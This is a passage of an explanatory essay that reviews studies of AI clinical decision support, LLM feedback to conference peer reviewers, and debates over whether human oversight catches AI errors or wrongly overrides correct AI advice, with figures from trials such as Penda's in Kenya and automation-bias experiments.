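Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Moving the check earlier solved that problem, but comments on the examination now arrive before the clinician has settled on a diagnosis, which makes the tool less purely a reviewer. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose, which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought looked like a cold. A yellow prompt about his fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to his heart and hear a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

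*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 without it. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran in the background and hid its warnings, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

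A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. After a month's introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

Those gains may partly reflect better record-keeping, because the graders saw only the notes and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. Pairs of graders who assessed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the graders and supplied several co-authors.

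The warnings did little at first. Between 35% and 40% of visits still had a red warning at the last check, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The reduction in treatment errors in the first month was only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had moved on. Penda sped up the tool, coached staff and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

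Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which an initial check came up red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpreted this as learning, which fits the argument from practice, though some of the drop may have come from clinicians learning what to write down to avoid a pop-up.

When the last check on treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red, so a clinician who took green as confirmation would often have been wrong.

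Patients did not report a clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for this follow-up. Two deaths illustrate the potential and limits of warnings. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the comparison group, where the software had generated red warnings but did not show them to the clinician. An infant in the AI group died although the software had recommended oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not yet display reliably.

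### The trial that followed

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), reports a randomised trial that examined whether better notes led to better health. The trial again used GPT-4o and enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses.

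Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the control group. The estimate is too uncertain to establish a benefit, and the trial was designed to detect only a halving of failures. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

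Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific areas of care such as antibiotic use, high blood pressure and child malnutrition. The tool improved experts' ratings of the records, although its effect on treatment is much less certain.

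The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2% (232 cases). The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of those the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to what happens when an organisation simply turns on an AI reviewer.

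### Feedback for peer reviewers

Peer review is a cleaner example of judging first, because reviewers submit a complete written judgment before they receive any feedback. The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference, received 11,603 papers and 44,831 reviews. In an experiment in October and November 2024, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly assigned about half of those reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

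About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and the system never changed their reviews.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The comparison is slightly uneven because the system sent no feedback on reviews it classed as already good enough. But even if reviewers revised none of the reviews that were assigned to the feedback group but received no feedback, the revision rate for the whole group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

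Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with their originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. The sample was favourable because its reviewers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, compared with 17.7% across all reviews. Authors in the feedback group wrote slightly longer replies to reviewers, possibly because the reviews gave them more to answer.

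The feedback barely affected which papers were accepted. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. This is unsurprising because the system was not given the reviewers' scores and was not designed to challenge them. It also seldom flagged misunderstandings, because its designers required a direct quotation from the paper as proof. The experiment is good evidence that many people will accept help in expressing a judgment, but it hardly tests whether they will abandon their judgment.

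### What judging first costs

Critics can object that AI review takes time. In the first AI Consult study, the median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician seeing patients back to back, that is about 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6. The gap grew with the number of checks in a visit, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time on the feedback. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that he was most excited about access to care, for example through AI drafts that let health workers see more patients. In that arrangement, AI would again make the first pass. Extra steps can also add mental load and reduce performance if they are too disruptive, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions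 for Execution Plans* (2026).

A professional who decides first and then dismisses every query from the AI is left with their own unaided judgment. That is a tolerable fallback when the two are about equally accurate, but a poor one when the AI is much better, as GPT-4 was in the diagnosis trial that Sánchez reviewed. The loss in accuracy grows as models improve.

People may also defend their first answer, especially if they have already told a patient or colleague what they think. Buçinca and colleagues cite older research in which people resisted unsolicited advice that contradicted their initial ideas. At ICLR, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After receiving feedback that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. That may have been a reasonable request, but it also let the reviewer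 keep the criticism after its original basis was gone. A colleague could settle disagreements so that people don't have to judge their own mistakes, but this would take more staff time.

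## Two opposite doubts about leaving the final say to a person

A person usually has the final say, whether AI drafts a report before a doctor opens the scan or questions the diagnosis afterwards. Many laws and hospital policies rely on this to make AI safe to use. Some critics think this is a mistake because people are too bad at overriding AI to protect anyone from a faulty system. Others think it is a mistake for the opposite reason, that people override good systems too often and reject correct answers.

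### What oversight rules ask of people

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. The documents set three kinds of requirement. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as European data-protection law does. Some require that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's answer. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the official can override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs other information too.

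Green argues that people cannot reliably do any of this. A clerk who approves everything satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Judges and caseworkers mostly have discretion already, but in the studies Green cites, people who departed from an algorithm usually made the result worse. Police in London instead trusted the algorithm too much, judging facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explanations that were supposed to help people understand an algorithm made them trust wrong advice more. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a risk score led judges and law students to give risk more weight.

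That evidence predates current AI, and some of it comes from experiments with lay volunteers. Green also mentions an exception in which staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare risk score, overrode many of its errors. "Cannot" is therefore too strong as a general rule. But Green's criticism of the policies still holds, because they rarely included evidence that officials could do what the rules required.

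Green then argues that such rules make bad tools easier to adopt. An agency might want overrides because it doubts the algorithm's accuracy, or because the algorithm ignores something that matters to the decision. In either case, Green says, the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it. A rule that puts a person in charge lets the agency use the algorithm without fixing it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. To get the benefit of the score without the danger, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider it at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

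Green proposes moving oversight of algorithms from individual officials to institutions, not letting algorithms run unsupervised by default. Before using an algorithm, an agency would publish a case for it, including experiments showing that staff can oversee it, and a democratically accountable body would approve or reject the plan. Green would allow mainly or wholly automated decisions where the task needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, and warns that too much human involvement in those cases could lower the quality of decisions. For some uses, such as facial recognition in policing, Green thinks better oversight could do harm by making an unjust system harder to oppose.

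### The clinician in the loop

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Clinician in the loop*. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the tool turns out to be right. An endocrinologist who trusts their own reading may still order the biopsy, so the power to override is a weaker safeguard when using it puts the professional at greater risk.

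Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from the developer to a doctor who is already short of time. In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call such oversight "symbolic reassurance", arguing that time pressure and automation bias reduce it to quick approval. Both arguments concern how clinics work, and neither establishes how often doctors let an error through.

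*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an audit of language-model advice at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, conducted by several of the researchers who later ran the Penda trial. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. Some clinicians might have written the same thing without the AI, so it did not necessarily cause all 67. In another 118 visits, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully dealt with. The clinicians often failed to screen out harmful advice, but the tool may still have done more good than harm.

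One response is to give clinicians what they need to oversee the AI. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The endocrinologist has the authority but may lack the time, and has little way of knowing how often the tool is wrong about cysts.

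Nicholson Price, a law professor, doubts that many clinics can supply all this. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that clinicians are poorly prepared to act as the final check, and that often no suitable clinician is available. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price gave the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to confirm each answer, which makes it useless to a clinic without one.

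According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price would begin by giving clinicians narrower, clearly defined duties. In the longer term, Price would have regulators test medical AI with minimal clinician oversight, as a tool that has to work where expertise is scarce. Once it was on the market, experts would check random samples of its output.

Spot checks protect patients differently from an override. Suppose a hospital's AI makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 1% wrong. Experts who audit 300 of them will find about three errors and leave about 97 uncorrected. The hospital learns whether the tool is still good enough to use, but the audit does little for this month's patients. It can also miss a problem confined to a small group. If 5% of patients belong to a group with a 5% error rate, the sample will contain about 15 of them, and there is a 46%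 chance that the AI made no errors on those 15. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that regular reporting does not capture worse performance on specific groups, so an audit would have to sample those groups more heavily.

### Good advice turned down

Critics on the other side start from experiments in which AI did better alone than with a professional in charge. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 trial discussed earlier, randomly assigned 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine to work through written cases with their usual resources, or with those resources and GPT-4. Raters who did not know which group a physician was in marked the reasoning.

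Physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% for physicians using only conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The confidence interval for the two-point difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with an interval from 2 to 30.

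As Sánchez points out, the trial did not test why the physicians gained so little. The result is evidence against human override only if the physicians rejected correct suggestions from GPT-4, but their prompts may have been too poor to produce any correct suggestions.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests that part of the gap comes from how physicians used the model. It tested a version of GPT-4 customised to support a structured exchange about each case. Clinicians scored 75% without AI. With it, they scored 82% or 85%, depending on the version of the exchange, within a few points of the model alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a physician who fails to get or accept their answers probably loses more than these physicians did.

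*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether the pattern holds beyond diagnosis by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which uses standard deviations so that results measured on different scales can be combined. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

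The second result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the contrast well, because its designers kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks:

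| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people changed correct AI answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones, a net loss of four correct answers per 100. On the birds, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

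Most of that AI was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the findings in *AutoAnalysis* by having AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by late October. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). But only 171 comparisons included the performance of the AI alone, and the results varied greatly between experiments. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded work that had not been peer reviewed, which tends to leave out tests of the newest models.

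The clinical evidence is much thinner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Only two reported diagnostic accuracy in a comparable form, and the pooled estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a very large fall in accuracy or a very large improvement. In two studies that scored diagnosis and treatment together, clinicians with AI scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians alone. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

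In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors published an essay in JAMA titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Drawing on results like these, they argue that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some medical tasks, perhaps many, by 2030.

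In one comparison cited in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay attributes the poor results of physicians working with AI partly to *algorithm aversion*, a tendency, strongest among trained experts, to distrust algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them also have money at stake: Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

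I find the essay persuasive about narrow tasks with a clear right answer and a large gap in accuracy, but less so about whole consultations, where someone must also notice when the patient's account is inconsistent.

### Four kinds of task

Relative accuracy is not enough to settle who should decide, since a less accurate person may still know the answers the AI gets wrong. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) therefore sort tasks by two things: whether the person or the AI is more accurate, and whether their errors complement each other. Errors complement each other when one tends to be right where the other is wrong. This gives four zones, illustrated here with results per 100 cases:

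| More accurate | Errors complement? | Example | Person right | AI right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 95 |
| Person | No | Fractures, with a tool that finds only obvious ones | 95 | 70 | 95 |
| AI | Yes | Difficult diagnoses | 75 | 90 | 94 |
| AI | No | Drug doses calculated from a patient's record | 90 | 98 | 98 |

The accuracy figures for birds are real, and the 95 assumes that the two make errors independently. The other three rows are invented.

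In the bird experiment, someone who always knew when to trust the AI could reach about 95% accuracy, and the participants reached 90%, so leaving the final say to them worked well. In the fracture example, the radiologist already finds every fracture the tool finds. The tool's marks might help to put urgent scans first, but as a check on the diagnosis they can only add false alarms.

The diagnosis example is the hardest. The physician is right in four of the ten cases the AI misses and wrong in 19 of the 90 it gets right, but can't tell from the screen which disagreements are which. Always accepting the AI's answer gives 90 correct diagnoses, compared with 75 if the physician always keeps their own. To do better than 90, the physician would have to correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce, so a disagreement should lead to another test or an independent opinion before anyone overrides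 the AI. Combining opinions can work in practice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians improved accuracy substantially, and that groups of several people and several models were the most reliable.

In the dosing example, the software and the nurse both work from the weight in the patient's record. If the weight is wrong, both get the wrong dose. A nurse who repeats the calculation cannot correct that error and may introduce a new one. Weighing the patient again would be a better use of the nurse's time.

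To use the framework, a hospital needs the person and the AI to answer the same cases separately, so that it can measure how far their errors overlap. The zone can also change with a software update. If the bird classifier improved from 73% to 90%, people at 81% would become less accurate than the classifier, although nothing on their screens had changed. Some decisions also have no correct answer to score. A court can eventually learn whether a defendant reoffended, but not whether a 20% risk justified jail. Green's proposal covers that kind of case because it is based on how much discretion the decision needs.

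### How each side answers the other

Both doubts can be justified, because the same people can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, as the general practitioners in Goddard's study did. The disagreement is over which failure should worry us more and what to do about it.

People who worry about blind acceptance can reply that an AI's average test score is a poor guide to how it fails somewhere new. Price cites a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of the building's environment instead of signs of disease. An average also hides the few errors that do the most damage. On this view, a weak human check is a reason to test the tool more rigorously before anyone uses it, and removing the check without that testing would be reckless.

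People who worry about lost advice can reply that a bad check also does harm. Some guidance that Green discusses treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Suppose the AI is right in 98 of 100 cases and a professional overrides ten to show independence. At least eight of those overrides discard a correct answer, so a rule meant to stop rubber-stamping would make decisions worse.

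Others reject the comparison behind the second view. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that doing better on measurable steps, such as naming a diagnosis, does not always give patients better care. He cites the Penda trial, where AI improved the records without a clear effect on treatment failure. This warning applies to the JAMA essay's evidence, but equally to claims that physicians with AI provide the best care.

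The American Medical Association defends the physician's role on different grounds. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, says that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. That distinction may justify keeping physicians involved, but it doesn't settle whether they should be able to overrule the AI, because a physician could explain a diagnosis, comfort the patient and discuss treatment without that power.

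### Where the views part

Six questions separate these positions, and most of them are open to evidence:

- Do professionals notice the AI's errors? Green and Price expect them to miss too many. Supporters of a human final say need them to catch enough to make up for the right answers they reject.
- Does it matter who answers first? Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people the AI's input before they decided, so its average may not apply when they judge first.
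- Do overrides fall on the right cases? They did with the birds and did not with the hotel reviews. Critics disagree about which of the two a court or clinic resembles.
- Can design help? Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024, but a link with larger gains over people alone in 2026. That link might reflect other features of the studies.
- What does long use do? Emanuel and colleagues expect physicians to lose skill as they rely on AI, and count this in favour of letting AI work alone. Someone who wants a working fallback could take the same prediction as a reason to make physicians practise.
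- Who answers for the result? Green wants agency leaders and vendors held to account instead of the frontline worker, who can become a "moral crumple zone" that absorbs blame for a system they barely control. If no clinician reviews the AI's decision, someone else has to be liable, and Axios reports that the law has largely left this open.

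## Do professionals notice when the AI's recommendation is wrong?

Real AI errors can take years to discover, so researchers usually test whether professionals notice errors by planting some. They choose cases with known answers, attach a wrong recommendation to a few, and count how often participants follow it. In nearly all of these experiments, the AI's role is to recommend.

People who notice the AI's errors override wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Overrides of wrong recommendations are not enough to show that someone noticed the errors, because a person who rejects recommendations at random will also reject some wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice drawn from several kinds of data, the gap between the two override rates was small. Participants overrode 44% of wrong recommendations and 32% of right ones with one version of the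 interface, and 35% and 23% with another. The interface changed how willing participants were to follow the AI, but hardly changed how well they could tell right recommendations from wrong ones. About two-thirds of all overrides rejected a correct recommendation.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment with planted errors, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

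| Experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the AI's right suggestions and corrected about 20% of its wrong ones, so their corrections are weak evidence that they could tell right from wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of the right suggestions and corrected 46% of the wrong ones, so they did notice many errors. Over all 40 mammograms, the averages imply that the inexperienced group rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for the AI's suggestions alone.

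The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary tests for healthy women.

The 60-point difference in the first row combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and the experiment cannot separate the two because nobody rated the mammograms without suggestions. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, right suggestions added 20 points and wrong ones took away 40. Goddard raised the same difficulty about older studies of computer advice.

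In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, from 2025, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless variations in the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. With three readers in each group, one unusually trusting novice could account for much of the fall, but the comparison shows that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. A larger simulation with more than 200 healthcare professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also found that wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to below the unaided level.

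The other small experiment tested omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers' eyes settled less often and for less time when the AI had failed to flag a cancer. This is unusually direct evidence of automation bias as Mosier and Skitka defined it, because the readers searched less as well as reaching wrong conclusions. But the test set contained far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, and ten readers are too few to estimate the loss in sensitivity reliably.

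### Trained physicians and a flawed chatbot

A radiologist can check an AI's mark by looking at the spot, but a physician who wants to check a chatbot's argument has to work through the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial should have been well prepared, because all had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically.

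Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o as well as the usual references. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

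Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, three of which had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was also optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably greater still among physicians who read the flawed advice.

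The trial cannot show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained physicians to compare with, who might have done much worse. The trial also had no group without advice. The 14 points measure the difference between good and bad advice, and a physician working alone might have scored between the two groups or outside them. The trial does show that a physician can know in principle that chatbots make plausible mistakes, have time and references to hand, and still accept one. The same team has since run a trial with 72 physicians to test whether a behavioural nudge helps.

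### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Participants in those experiments never found out whether they had been right. Practising doctors sometimes find out, and might learn from this that a tool is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that opportunity in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 participants.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. A label attributed to an AI described half of them as highly sensitive to a drug still under development and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. The drug worked in the first experiment but did nothing in the second, where most patients got better anyway.

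| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high" group (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" group (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

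Following the labels was reasonable for the first few patients. By the sixtieth, the physicians had seen enough to doubt the labels, but they still rated the drug as much more effective in the "high sensitivity" group. When the drug worked, an average physician withheld it from about 13 patients with the "low" label, and roughly seven more of those patients would have recovered with it.

Part of the explanation is that acting on a false label can make it look correct. In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered, about 19 of 30 compared with 14 of 30 in the other group. A physician who counted only recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician had to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, but the average physician had only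 about three untreated patients in the "high sensitivity" group. A hospital that uses a classification to decide who gets treatment could make the same mistake with real patients.

In the second experiment, recovery did not depend on treatment, so the tally did not support the labels, yet the physicians still believed them. They also believed that the drug worked. This second mistake may have little to do with AI, since people often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover without it. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public in 2025, using labels they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. The experiments had no comparison group of physicians who saw no labels, or who saw labels from a human expert, so they cannot show how much attributing the labels to an AI affected the physicians' beliefs.

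Participants also had less information than a real doctor, who would know the patient's history and might know whether anyone had validated the classifier. They saw only a label, a choice and an outcome, and nobody told them whether the system was experimental. Vinas and colleagues think many participants assumed it had already passed its tests.

### Errors nobody planted

Another drawback of planted errors is that researchers choose them, so they may be subtler or cruder than the mistakes a real system makes. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by using the unaltered output of a working cell detector. The team trained the detector on one set of breast-cancer images and applied it to tissue from other sources as well. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the 20 images and too high or too low on the rest. The 7% rate at which the 28 experts overturned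 correct judgments, discussed earlier, therefore reflects a real system's mistakes.

Half of the readings took place against a ten-second countdown. Experts reversed a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 readings each. But when they did, their estimates ended up further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points on average, against 19.4). They also gave the AI's figure more weight when rushed (0.54 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). With 19 reversals in each condition, the researchers did not run a statistical test on the difference in severity, so that finding is weaker than the increase in reliance.

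Relying on the AI under time pressure may have been reasonable. Without it, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With it, the average error went from 11.7 to 12.2, so rushed experts with the AI still did better than unhurried experts without it. A countdown is an odd way to imitate a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens still waiting.

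The number of errors that get through depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how often people catch it. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than clinical systems produce. At that rate, even Dratsch's most experienced radiologists would let through about 16 wrong suggestions per 100 mammograms. If the AI were wrong on 2% of mammograms and they still caught 45.5% of its errors, they would let through about one per 100. They might catch fewer, though, because rare errors give people less reason to stay alert. High error rates in experiments therefore exaggerate the total damage and may make people seem more vigilant than they would be in practice.

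Disease is also usually more common in these tests than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a reader study in which half of the mammograms came from women with cancer. Ordinary screening finds cancer in about five women per 1,000. Radiologists who expect that much cancer will probably read a suspicious mark differently than they would in a clinic.

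### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who proposed the four kinds of task described earlier, object that wrong information misleads people whoever supplies it. If they are right, these experiments measured the effect of advice in general, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for much of that effect. Neither Qazi's trial nor the mammogram experiment can test this objection, because neither included wrong advice from a human.

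In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays with the help of written advice. Human experts wrote all of the advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases for each participant. Half of the participants believed the advice came from an AI, and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

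Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups of physicians, and labeling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but this did not show in their diagnoses. The estimates don't rule out a modest effect of the label, but they are evidence against the idea that physicians follow wrong advice mainly because a machine gave it.

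Newer work on the source of advice has mostly measured people's opinions, with mixed results. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a 2023 follow-up in which all the advice was right, physicians rated AI advice above human advice, the reverse of what radiologists had done in 2021. They were most accurate when the advice was labelled as AI and came with marks on the image. But in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), members of the public considered medical advice slightly less reliable if its label mentioned AI. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) compared advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse and ChatGPT, and found that the source had only a small influence on whether people thought someone should take the advice.

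None of this contradicts the 2021 result, in which radiologists' comments about the AI's advice poorly predicted whether they followed it. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites older work in which people penalised a machine adviser more than a human one for the same error rate.

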